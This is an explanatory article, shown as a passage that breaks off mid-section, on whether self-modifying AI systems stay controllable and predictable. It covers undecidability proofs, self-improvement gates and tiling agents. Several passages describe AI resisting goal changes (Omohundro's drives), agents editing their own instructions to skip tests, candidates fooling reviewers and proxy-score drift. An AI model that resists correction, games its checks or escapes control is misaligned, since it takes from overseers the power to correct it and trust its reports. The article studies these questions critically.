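# Controllability and predictability of large, self-modifying AI systems as they scale

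## What controllability, predictability and self-modification mean

Engineers want any machine to be controllable and predictable. A lift is controllable if it goes to the floor a passenger selects and a technician can halt it. It is predictable if the maintenance firm can tell roughly when the cable will wear out. Both are harder to achieve in a modern artificial intelligence (AI) system, because nobody writes out its behaviour rule by rule. Developers train a model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, on large amounts of data, and its behaviour emerges from the training. They often then connect the model to a memory, software tools and other models to make an agent, which can work through a long task with little help.

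An agent of this kind can also change itself by saving notes, writing itself new tools, or helping to build the model that will replace it. Researchers disagree about whether people can still steer AI systems and predict their behavior as the systems grow larger, gain more interacting parts, and change themselves without a person approving each change. Part of the disagreement comes from using words loosely. For example, "control" may mean a stop button or a guarantee about the far future.

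### Controllability

Controllability is how reliably people can keep a system's behaviour within limits they choose, and correct or stop the system when it leaves them. The closest thing to an official account is *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from ISO and IEC, the two bodies that set international engineering standards. To be controllable, a system must show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act on it, and must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The controller may be a person or another external agent, so one program supervising another can meet the definition. ISO/IEC says a system that can no longer receive or execute instructions is in an "out of control state", and lists ordinary faults as causes, such as a dropped connection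 or a shortage of resources. Writers on AI risk use "loss of control" for a much larger problem, which comes in degrees, where AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible.

People can control a machine in several ways, and a system can perform well under one and badly under another. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) illustrates four of them with a self-driving car. In the first three, the passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls onto the shoulder. Under aligned control, its software infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom, and it drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the passenger says nothing, and the car stops at the gym because its software infers that the passenger could use a workout.

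Under direct command, the system does what it is told, like the car that stops where it stands. This gives the person the most say over each act, but the result is only as good as the order. Supervision with correction fits the ISO/IEC definition of control, which is to monitor the output, compare it with the expected output and correct the difference. The supervisor must be able to tell when the output is wrong, which becomes difficult once a system writes a thousand pages of code overnight. Under reliable delegation, a person sets the goal and the limits and leaves the steps to the system, so the car may choose the rest stop but not the destination. In the gym example the car chooses the destination too, and Yampolskiy counts this as a case where the AI is in control. The ability to stop a system requires the least of the human, who only has to notice that something has gone wrong. It also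 achieves the least, since stopping the system does not undo an email or a bank transfer it has already sent.

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) addresses how much control people should keep, using "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu say control requires that people understand how the system reaches its decisions, that they can intervene effectively, and that someone can trace responsibility back to a person afterwards. They would let AI act alone on low-risk work such as data entry, require human supervision of its proposals in content moderation, and leave the final decision to people when the system controls a surgical robot or a weapon. But sorting tasks by risk leaves a gap when systems modify themselves, because an agent can save a shortcut during data entry and later apply it to a task where errors do harm.

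### Predictability

Predictability is how well someone can say in advance what a system will do, what it will be able to do, or when it will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes it as how well people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety, at any scale from one user's query to the direction of the whole field.

Predictions about an AI system can concern its individual actions, outcomes, capabilities or failures, and a chess program shows the difference. Someone who plays worse than the program cannot reliably predict its next move, because if she could, she would play as well as it does. But she can predict the outcome with near certainty, which is that she will lose. Predicting capabilities means estimating how strong next year's version will be, and predicting failures means identifying which odd positions will make the program blunder.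 Being good at one kind of prediction helps surprisingly little with the others, and people need different kinds for different purposes. A supervisor who checks every step has to predict individual actions at least well enough to recognise a wrong one. Someone who delegates doesn't need to predict individual actions but has to know about outcomes and failures. A company deciding whether to train a larger model needs to forecast its capabilities.

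The failures that matter are often rare, so average scores hide them. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, compares an AI that completes all ten tasks at difficulty 100 with another that completes nine out of ten at difficulty 110 and fails badly on the tenth. Their average scores are almost the same, but only the consistent one is suitable for a self-driving car.

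If testers run a system 1,000 times and see no failure, they can rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000, with roughly 95% confidence. A system that fails at that rate would still pass the test about one time in twenty, since 0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05. If users then run the system a million times a day, it could fail some 3,000 times daily. ISO/IEC treats this kind of uncertainty strictly, classing uncertain states as a subset of unsafe ones.

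### Levels of self-modification

Self-modification is any lasting change that a system makes to its own weights, memory, tools, instructions, code or successor (the version that results). A chatbot modifies itself if it saves the preferred tone for future conversations, but not if it adjusts its tone only for the current one.

| What changes | Example | Who normally approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | An agent saves a note that a customer prefers refunds and reads it again next week | Usually nobody, though users can often read and delete the notes |
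| Instructions | An agent adds "skip the slow tests" to the standing text it reads before each task | The developer writes the original; where the agent may edit it, often nobody checks each edit |
| Tools | An agent writes a script that converts invoices and keeps it for reuse | A user may approve the first run, less often the contents |
| Workflow | An agent adds a second agent to check its drafts, or drops one that slows it down | The developer sets the default; some agents rearrange it without asking |
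| Weights | A system goes on training on its users' corrections while in use | The developer's staff, who normally train and test a new version before release |
| Training code | An AI system rewrites part of the program that trains the next model | An engineer who reviews the change |
| Successor | An AI system helps to design, train and test the model that replaces it | The developer's management, which decides on release |

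Practices differ between companies and products, so the right-hand column describes only what is common. People focus mostly on weights, training code and successors, even though AI systems now write much of the code that engineers review. Memory can change many times an hour without anyone looking. Even a light change can have a large effect. For example, an agent that tells itself to skip the slow tests has changed its behaviour on every later task.

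The gate is the test or reviewer that decides whether a change goes through. An engineer who reads the new code is a gate, and so is a program that runs the new version on a set of tasks and keeps it if the score goes up. An automatic gate like this relies on a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for the quality people care about, so it works only as well as the score tracks that quality.

The ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) uses "continuous learning" to mean training that continues while a system is in operation. It reserves "autonomy" for systems that can modify their intended domain of use or their goal without outside intervention, control or oversight. By that definition, a driverless taxi that can change neither is automated, even if it is advertised as autonomous.

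Self-modification becomes recursive self-improvement when each version helps to build a more capable next version. Writers often compare this with a nuclear chain reaction. Turchin thinks the comparison is misleading because neutrons physically multiply, whereas intelligence is a measure, and someone has to test each new version extensively to learn whether it is better. He still sees a risk. He argues that the process could begin in a system that is good at writing code but has no general intelligence, and that such a system would have no good model of what people want.

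### Why one round of tests may not be enough

A test result applies to later use if the system stays the same and operates under conditions like those of the test. Automatic adaptation changes the system, and interaction among many parts changes the conditions each part operates under.

Both features appear in a June 2026 *Science* editorial on AI outrunning human understanding, by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL. According to Báo Gia Lai's *Cảnh báo AI đang tiến hóa vượt ngoài tầm hiểu biết*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, they describe three trends. AI systems increasingly design and improve other AI systems in ways that people can hardly follow. Groups of agents communicate in forms that may drift away from human language and thought. And AI systems infer people's fears and needs from their online behaviour. Horvitz and West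 worry more about people's declining understanding of the technology than about its growing power.

Interaction between parts of a system can cause failures that tests of each part alone miss, even when those tests are accurate. Suppose one agent summarises incoming email and another pays invoices based on the summaries. Tested separately, the summariser occasionally drops a word, which seems harmless, and the payer acts on the summaries as intended. When the two are connected, the payer can pay a fraudulent bill because the summariser dropped the word "not". The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs and 100 parts form 4,950, not counting groups of three or more.

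Turchin similarly argues that the number of possible internal states in a single system rises exponentially with the number of variables, so a more complex AI either needs exponentially more testing for hidden failure modes or accumulates bugs at each stage. This probably overstates how much testing a well-built system needs, because engineers restrict which parts can affect which and test the remaining connections rather than every combination. It is less clear whether such restrictions hold when agents pass free text to one another and can add connections themselves.

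Adaptation raises a different difficulty, because a system that changes after testing is no longer the one the testers examined. ISO/IEC recommends that designers choose system states that qualified people can observe, that last long enough for tests, and that operators can enter through a defined set of operations. Designers can do this during design and development, but if the system rewrites its own workflow six months later, it may have states that nobody listed.

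The obvious remedy is to test the system again after each change, but detecting a small change can take many trials. Turchin reports, citing a chess programmer, that confirming a 1% improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games. Even 10,000 games give only weak evidence. In his example, one program wins 5,050 games and loses 4,950, but if the two were equally strong, it would do at least that well by luck about one time in six (ignoring draws). At the same win rate, a result two standard deviations from even would take about 40,000 games. Nobody has a measure of whether a changed agent still deals honestly with customers that is as clear as the result of a chess game.

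Both features can also make systems easier to control. An agent that saves a note about its last mistake may fail less often, and Turchin points out that different AIs fail differently, so they may find each other's errors. Definitions alone cannot show how these effects balance as systems grow.

### Three positions on whether control is possible

Yampolskiy holds that full control of advanced AI is impossible in principle, and that the best people can hope for is "Safer AI", never AI that is 100% safe. His claim concerns the hardest case, a superintelligence that improves itself recursively, and he grants that a fixed tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable. He means "impossible" in the mathematical sense, as something proved from stated axioms. He puts the burden of proof on those who think control is possible, because nobody has shown that the control problem has a solution and the field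 simply assumes that it does. His conclusion depends on an all-or-nothing standard. Where the survival of humanity is at stake, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". But someone could accept that full control is impossible and still care a great deal whether a system fails once in a thousand uses or once in a billion.

One of his arguments is that we can't have both control and safety, because people in control may give contradictory or malevolent orders, and if an AI is in control, people are not. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the danger of bad orders shows only that a controllable machine can do harm in the wrong hands, not that the machine is uncontrollable.

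Yampolskiy also quotes many people who think that control is hard but achievable with enough work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, wrote that it should be possible "in principle and in difficult practice" to build an AI that keeps its chosen preferences while it improves itself. He objected that calling this impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, which a single counterexample would refute. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called a good-enough solution "feasible but not easy". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that early failures are poor evidence, because clean algorithmic problems are usually solved within ten years or turn out to be provably impossible. Yampolskiy complains that these are mostly personal opinions, which is fair, and he finds the same lack of rigour among those who share his conclusion. Even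 if the problem is solvable, it may not be likely to be solved in time. Yudkowsky said that he would feel relaxed about it given 200 years and no penalty for failure, but in 2017 he bet that unaligned AI would destroy the world by 2030, in the hope that making the bet would improve the odds.

The most optimistic view is that AI systems become easier to control as they become more capable. Self-driving cars give this view some support, since pulling onto the shoulder takes more skill than stopping dead, and a more capable car can follow the intent of an order as well as its letter. Russell adds that people have left vast written and filmed records of what they do and how others react, and he expects the technology for learning human values from those records to arrive long before superintelligence. Manufacturers also have a financial incentive, since one household robot that cooked the cat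 for dinner would put the industry out of business. Capable systems might also help check other systems, which is one hope behind scalable oversight, a family of methods by which weaker supervisors, human or AI, check stronger AI systems.

It is doubtful that a system will respect what people want just because it has a good model of it. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, write that greater intelligence is no threat as long as the system strives only to help people achieve their own goals, but that control may be nearly impossible if the system is far more intelligent than they are and is trying to escape.

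These views are more compatible than the debate suggests. AI systems could follow human intentions better every year and still never be guaranteed to follow them. Only measurement can show whether systems are improving in this way, but a claim about every possible system needs a proof.

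## Proofs that no general test can certify an AI system's behaviour

The mathematical case against controllability goes back to a result Alan Turing published in 1936. Some computer programs finish and give an answer, and others run forever. Turing proved that no program can correctly predict which of these will happen for every program and input. This is called the halting problem. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every input.

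### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The proof starts by supposing that a perfect halting tester, H, exists. A programmer could then write a program, D, that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. D loops forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will loop forever. H is wrong about D either way, so a perfect halting tester cannot exist. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare H to a librarian's catalogue that states whether each book will ever have a sequel. The catalogue fails when an author looks up his own entry and then does the opposite.

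People can often still work out what an individual program will do. Computer scientists have studied this with tiny abstract machines, looking for the ones that run longest before they stop. Among machines with five working states, the record holder stops after 47,176,870 steps. When *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) described the search, about 40 other machines appeared to run forever, but nobody had proved it. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the last of these cases in 2024. Its members needed a range of methods, and no method works for machines of every size.

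In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result about whether programs stop to almost anything else a program might do. Under Rice's theorem, a property is undecidable if it depends only on a program's behaviour and some programs have it while others don't. For example, no program can correctly answer "Does this program ever output a credit card number?" for all programs. The theorem doesn't apply to whether a program is shorter than 100 lines, which is easy to check because it depends on the program's text.

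The proof turns a test for the property into a test for halting. Suppose a program q outputs a credit card number. To find out whether some other program M halts, we can write a new program that runs M, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like q. The new program outputs the number exactly when M halts. A reliable test for whether programs output credit card numbers would therefore determine whether M halts, and Turing showed that no program can do this in general. The same argument works for any other property the theorem covers.

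The theorem does not cover questions about what a program does within a fixed number of steps. Whether a program gives the right answer within a million steps, for example, can be checked by running it for that long. Much of the argument about what these proofs mean for AI depends on this exception.

### A test for harm would solve the halting problem

Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to argue that nobody can reliably contain a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person. They assume a favourable case in which engineers have already written perfectly reliable safety rules in code. Containment then needs two programs. The first, Harm(R, D), takes any program R and its input D and determines whether running R on D would harm people. The second, Control(R, D), runs R on D only if the first program finds that it would not.

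The proof that Harm, a program that decides whether any given program will harm people, cannot exist uses a second program called HaltHarm. HaltHarm takes any program T and input I, runs T on I in isolation from the outside world, and then, if T finishes, carries out an explicitly harmful operation. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I, so a working Harm program could be used to solve the halting problem, which no program can solve.

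Proofs that no test works for every program leave open whether one could work for a particular AI, which is a single program. Alfonseca and colleagues partly address this by assuming that a superintelligence can simulate any other program and may receive any program as part of its input. The halting problem then applies to that single program, because a test would have to cover every possible input. An agent that can write and run code already meets this assumption, apart from the limits of its memory.

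The larger weakness is their definition of containment, which requires a guard that stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A guard could meet either requirement alone, but not both. One that blocks every program containing a call to the harmful operation would deal safely with every case in the proof. Its only mistake would be to block some harmless programs, those in which T never finishes and the harmful line never runs.

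Even Yampolskiy, who thinks that full control is impossible, notes that the proof succeeds "only for arbitrary programs". The journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), attracted wide press attention. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument does not rule out practical safety work.

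Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They write that engineers do prove things about restricted classes of programs, and use these methods in applications such as train scheduling. But they think a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work under such restrictions. They may be right, but this is a judgement about what useful machines need, and the theorem doesn't support it. They also point out that superintelligent machines would run on general-purpose programming languages. This shows little, since programmers routinely write programs in those languages that provably stop.

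Similar reasoning still appears in prominent journals. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, argue from undecidability that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable. Like Yampolskiy's argument, theirs depends heavily on requiring alignment to be perfect. They propose letting AI agents with different aims keep one another in check. In their experiments, chatbots held ten ethical debates, with 1,029 comments in all, and open models changed their opinions more readily than proprietary ones. These experiments test neither the theorem nor whether a mixture of disagreeing agents would prevent harm.

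### A gate that judges its own system's changes

A self-modifying system needs a verdict every time it proposes a change. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, examine what an automatic gate can guarantee in that position. They call the current version p and the proposed version q. The gate V reads both, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects q. There is also a true score J, which measures what people actually care about and which may be impossible to compute. Ideally the gate would have two properties:

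- Soundness: if V accepts q, then J(q) > J(p). The gate never lets through a change that is not an improvement.
- Completeness: if J(q) > J(p), then V accepts q. The gate never blocks a real improvement.

No automatic gate can have both. To prove it, Moser and colleagues choose about the simplest score imaginable. A program scores 1 if it finishes and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. Now let q be a program that runs the gate on the pair (p, q), finds out the verdict on itself, and then does whatever makes the verdict wrong. (A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can work with its own code in this way.)

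| Verdict on q | Output of q | True score of q | The gate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0, no better than p | It let through a non-improvement, so it is not sound |
| Reject | 1 | 1, better than p | It blocked an improvement, so it is not complete |

The candidate is good exactly when the gate rejects it. Moser and colleagues claim no new mathematical techniques and say that, for a gate judging one candidate, their theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They add the explicit candidate, which they compare to an AI system that has learned to predict its reviewer. The comparison is imperfect because a language model that flatters an automatic reviewer may get a bad change accepted, but rejecting the change wouldn't make it good.

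Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can't reliably pick out one improvement from a list of proposals, if there is one. This holds even though the gate doesn't have to judge every candidate and may read the code that generates the list. They construct a list whose first entry is a new candidate q and whose other entries are all copies of p. The candidate q runs the search procedure and outputs 0 if the procedure selects q, which makes q worthless. Otherwise q outputs 1, which makes it the only improvement on the list, so the procedure has either returned a copy of p or wrongly reported that there was no improvement. This result is the more informative of the two because Rice's theorem does not cover this easier-looking task.

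Randomness doesn't help. If a gate flipped coins and gave the wrong verdict at most a third of the time, someone could run it on every possible sequence of coin flips and accept the candidate if at least half the runs accepted it. That would produce a gate with no randomness and no errors, which cannot exist. Hiding the gate makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists, and a system can learn a good deal about a hidden gate from the gate's past verdicts.

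The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program that always finishes. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automatic loop. This is a sensible precaution, but the person consulted may still judge badly.

### Guarantees under a time limit

Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by setting limits in advance. The gate tests a fixed number of proposals, allows a fixed time to generate each one, and runs each candidate for at most T steps. A candidate scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within those steps. The gate can then try every proposal in turn and return the first that beats the current version.

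The time limit also removes the problem posed by the troublesome candidate. To compute the gate's verdict, the candidate would have to run the gate, which takes more than T steps in total because it runs candidates for up to T steps each. The candidate therefore runs out of time and scores 0.

For agents that act in an environment, the guarantee also requires a finite list of possible actions and observations, a limit on the number of moves and on the computing time for each, and a computable rule that gives the exact probability of every response from the environment. An agent playing a board game with dice can meet these conditions, but one that emails strangers cannot, because nobody has an exact rule for how strangers reply.

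The recovered guarantees also apply only to the score under the time limit, which is a proxy score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the proxy rises every time while the true score falls. Here is their construction with ten tasks and five updates, where a slow answer is one that arrives after the time limit:

| Version | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Proxy score | True score |
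|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After update 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| After update 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update speeds up one slow correct answer and makes another wrong. The gate records the gain but not the loss, because a slow correct answer fails the timed test just as a wrong one does. This example involves no self-reference or cheating, so it is a more realistic worry than the candidate that reverses its own verdict. The numbers are still contrived, since the system starts out failing every timed test. The example proves that drift can happen under a perfectly reliable gate, but experiments are needed to find out how often real agents lose safe behaviour this way.

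Retesting from time to time with a longer limit is a partial remedy. In the example, one long test after the first update would show that the true score had dropped from 10 to 9. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast drift could grow if the system adapts to the retesting schedule.

### Whether a safety certificate survives the next change

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the much stronger claim that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

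Gumbau Mezquita's argument relies mainly on Rice's theorem for a fixed system that may receive any input. For a system that changes, he represents self-modification as a rule that turns each version into the next. He then considers whether the rule preserves a program's safety status, meaning that a safe program stays safe or an unsafe one stays unsafe. His assumptions guarantee that this happens for some programs and not for others. If the rule also depends only on a program's behaviour, Rice's theorem covers this property too, so it is undecidable. He describes this result as Rice's theorem "one level up", which fairly reflects how much it adds.

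His stronger conclusion does not follow, because the theorem is about programs whose safety nobody has established, whereas a developer wants to know whether a version already known to be safe will stay safe. In one of his own examples, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and each modification produces a program that can answer for at most one input. The theorem applies to this modification rule, yet the next version of a safe program will always be unsafe, so a developer can predict the outcome. Other rules do make the developer's question undecidable, but then the difficulty comes from the rule, and developers have some control over which changes a system may make.

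A system could, for instance, go on learning indefinitely behind an output filter that it cannot alter. Its behaviour would never settle, but any guarantee the filter provides would still hold. Gumbau Mezquita himself accepts that the theorem may not apply to a system that is allowed only a restricted set of changes, though the restriction would somewhat limit its self-improvement.

Two of his simpler observations are more useful in practice. If a new version starts work before the verifier has finished checking it, it acts unchecked until then. And a verifier that inspects a finite set of inputs will pass a program that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. Neither point needs deep mathematics, and both apply to ordinary software testing. He concedes that whether any particular system ever escapes verification in such a way is an empirical question.

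### Whether a weaker mind can predict a stronger one

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a separate short proof, which does not rely on computability, that humans cannot predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could would be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. A weaker chess player cannot foresee a stronger program's moves for the same reason. Even someone who knew the superintelligence's goals could not predict all its decisions.

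Yampolskiy points out that the developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, knew it would try to win but not which move it would choose on each turn. But his proof rules out much less than it seems to. A weak player can predict many of a strong program's moves on her own, such as retaking a queen, and she can predict all of them by running an identical copy with the same settings, without getting any better at chess. The proof does not account for this because it equates predicting a decision with being clever enough to make it. Developers do something similar when they test a model before release, which works as long as the tested copy meets the same conditions as the released one.

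Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can beat chance and that outcomes can be easier to predict than actions. He discusses "Vingean uncertainty", in which an observer becomes less sure of a program's next action, but surer of the final result, as the program gets more capable. For example, a weak chess player may expect to lose to a strong one without knowing how. Some outcomes are predictable for other reasons. Even a very intelligent agent, for instance, should not be able to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry.

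Predicting that a system will achieve its goal is more reassuring when people know what the goal is. In chess, everyone knows what counts as winning and that the program aims to win. If nobody is sure what a system is aiming for, people can infer very little about what will happen from the prediction that it will succeed.

A more gradual version of the argument comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. To choose well in a complicated environment, the agent needs a model of how it works. A more intelligent agent has a better model, so an observer must reproduce a model better than her own to predict the agent's actions. On this account, prediction gets harder with every increase in intelligence, long before superintelligence.

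The argument's weak step is assuming that the observer needs the whole model. A passenger can predict that a taxi will reach the airport without knowing the streets as the driver does. Skill can also make behaviour more regular. In a chess endgame with only one winning move, an observer who has looked up that move will predict a grandmaster's choice more reliably than a beginner's. So the argument makes it plausible that detailed prediction gets harder as systems improve, but does not prove that every kind of prediction does.

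### Systems built for checking

Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem but think people draw the wrong lesson from it. The theorem is about arbitrary programs, so engineers can still build a particular program whose behaviour they can check. Melo and colleagues propose starting with components that have proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties, which would yield an unlimited number of systems with the same guarantees.

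Halting is the property Melo and colleagues care about most. A standard neural network always halts, because data pass through a fixed number of layers. An input of L bits has 2^L possible values, and a tester could try them all in principle but not in practice. A 300-bit input, about the length of a short sentence, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem in its strict form does not apply to them. Melo and colleagues do not find this very reassuring, because checking every state of one computer would take a far larger computer.

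Melo and colleagues' more practical proposal is a filter, in which a second program, the judge, checks each output of the network and replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless standard one. The judge does not need to predict the network's behaviour because it checks outputs that already exist. The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and they say that defining such a judge is the main practical difficulty.

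An agent calls a model repeatedly until some condition is met, so the loop may never halt even if each call does. A judge that approves outputs one by one may also miss harm caused by a series of individually acceptable outputs. A counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps ensures that the loop halts. Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the agent a goal whose value falls the longer it runs. This is less secure than a counter because it works only if the agent pursues the goal it was given.

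Halting makes it possible in principle to check a system, but it does not make the system aligned, as Melo and colleagues say. It also does not undo any harm done before the program stops.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that Melo and colleagues have only moved the problem. He grants that exhaustive search can check a single fixed, finite system, though the search may take impossibly long. But he argues that a self-modifying AI needs a guarantee covering any configuration it might adopt next, and a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot implies that no program can decide for every safety rule whether it holds in all finite systems. This objection is decisive only against someone who wants one certificate for all future versions. A developer who halts the system after each change and checks the new version needs a certificate only for that version. These checks cause delay, which could be large for an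 agent that rewrites its notes many times an hour.

The remaining option is to give up completeness and have the gate reject any change it cannot verify. Moser and colleagues describe a gate that accepts a change only if there is a formal proof that it is an improvement. Such a gate is sound, but they show that it must miss infinitely many real improvements.

The infinitely many missed improvements need not include any that matter. The paper's simple score only requires a program to output 1, so running a good candidate to the end always proves that it is good. An improvement can escape proof only if the current version runs forever and nobody can prove that it does, and few developers would keep such a version. The limitation is more serious for a property like "never causes harm on any input". The candidate then needs a proof covering unlimited cases, and many useful systems may have none.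 Löb's theorem further limits a system that must prove such things about its own successor, because it restricts what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.

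## Theories of whether an agent keeps its goals when it rewrites itself

Other theorists ask which changes an agent would choose if no gate stopped it, and whether it would have the same goals afterwards. If a system's goals survive every rewrite, people who know those goals can predict a good deal about its successors. But if the goals are wrong, a system that protects them is hard to correct.

### Why an agent might protect its goals

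Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and to protect their goals. He calls these tendencies drives, meaning they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He reasons that an agent judges a proposed change by its current goals. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a post on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess robot that someone wants to alter so that it also plays checkers. The altered robot would play less chess, which is worse by the robot's current goal, so the robot resists. It rejects the change through the same calculation that picks its chess moves, without needing fear or attachment.

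Omohundro allows for rare exceptions. A system that has run out of money might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might prefer partly altered goals to destruction. These cases are more consistent with his argument than they seem, because the system still judges the change by its original goals.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical agent called the Gödel machine. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) says the machine may rewrite any part of its own code at any step, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected future utility. Utility is a number that measures how well an outcome satisfies the agent's goal. The machine uses its current utility function in the proof, so a rewrite that changed its goal from chess to checkers would normally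 fail this requirement.

Moser and colleagues showed that a machine that accepts only provable improvements must miss some real ones. The proofs also rest on assumptions about the machine's hardware and surroundings, and if those are wrong, the machine can accept a harmful rewrite despite a valid proof. If the new code also relies on proofs, the old machine must also establish that those proofs are reliable, which is a further difficulty.

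### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which in turn approve more such agents. They call this "tiling" because the pattern repeats. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to the most straightforward design.

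Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem holds for any statement P:

*If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.*

One might expect a sound system to endorse its own proofs across the board. Löb's theorem shows that T can endorse its proof of a statement only if it can already prove the statement. The quickest derivation uses Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

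1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true".
2. Add the axiom "P is false" to T, and call the larger system T*. It follows in T* that T does not prove P.
3. If T does not prove P, then adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. So T* has just proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, T* must be inconsistent. "P is false" therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves P.

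Suppose an agent A acts only when T proves that an action is safe. A considers building B, a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.

1. Before building B, A must prove in T that whatever B does will be safe.
2. A can prove that B will take an action only if T proves the action safe.
3. To finish the argument, A needs to prove, for every action B might take, "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".
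4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T also proves safe directly.

A would therefore have to check B's possible actions one by one, which removes most of the reason for building B. A also cannot adopt a formal system that can prove that all its own theorems are true, because by Löb's theorem such a system would prove every statement, including that every action is safe.

A can avoid the problem by using a stronger system than B's, with an extra axiom that B's proofs are reliable. But B can then approve only a successor with a still weaker system. An agent that starts with 100 layers of such axioms can approve a chain of 100 successors, each able to prove less than the one before, and the last cannot approve any successor. B may be perfectly safe even if A cannot prove it.

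Later work solved part of this problem. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a program that accepts a replacement if it can prove that the replacement will not fail in fewer steps than the program itself would. It accepts an exact copy, since a copy cannot fail sooner than the original. The safety argument goes one step at a time. The program does not fail at the first step, so no replacement it accepts does either, so the program cannot fail within two steps, and so on. The argument still requires a human reader to assume that proofs in arithmetic are reliable, but the program never has to prove this. The post leaves open how far this toy result generalises.

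The other repair gives up certainty. Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove, but an agent might be 99% confident in its successor's conclusions without proving that they are right. Logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, made this idea precise by assigning probabilities to mathematical statements as if they were prices in a betting market. It adjusts them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. A reasoner that uses this method learns to trust its future beliefs. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability of 90%, it treats the statement as about 90% likely now. However, the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. Logical induction also doesn't specify how a self-modifying agent should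 act on its beliefs.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport address that second problem in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he gave no positive result. They sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility under versions of "updateless" decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best from its starting beliefs. An agent that revised its plan after each observation might want to bind its later self in advance, and keeping to the original plan removes that motive.

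*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys difficulties that these results don't remove. A real agent is part of the world it models, so its model must fit inside that world, and it must reason about itself as one more physical object. Building a successor makes this harder, because the successor is meant to think of things the original agent could not.

### Three ways to value the future

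Everitt and colleagues set aside the problem of proof. They consider agents that choose perfectly and can change themselves in any way at any time, and work out which changes such agents would make. The answer depends on whose goals and whose behaviour the agent uses when it evaluates the future, a detail that a designer could easily overlook.

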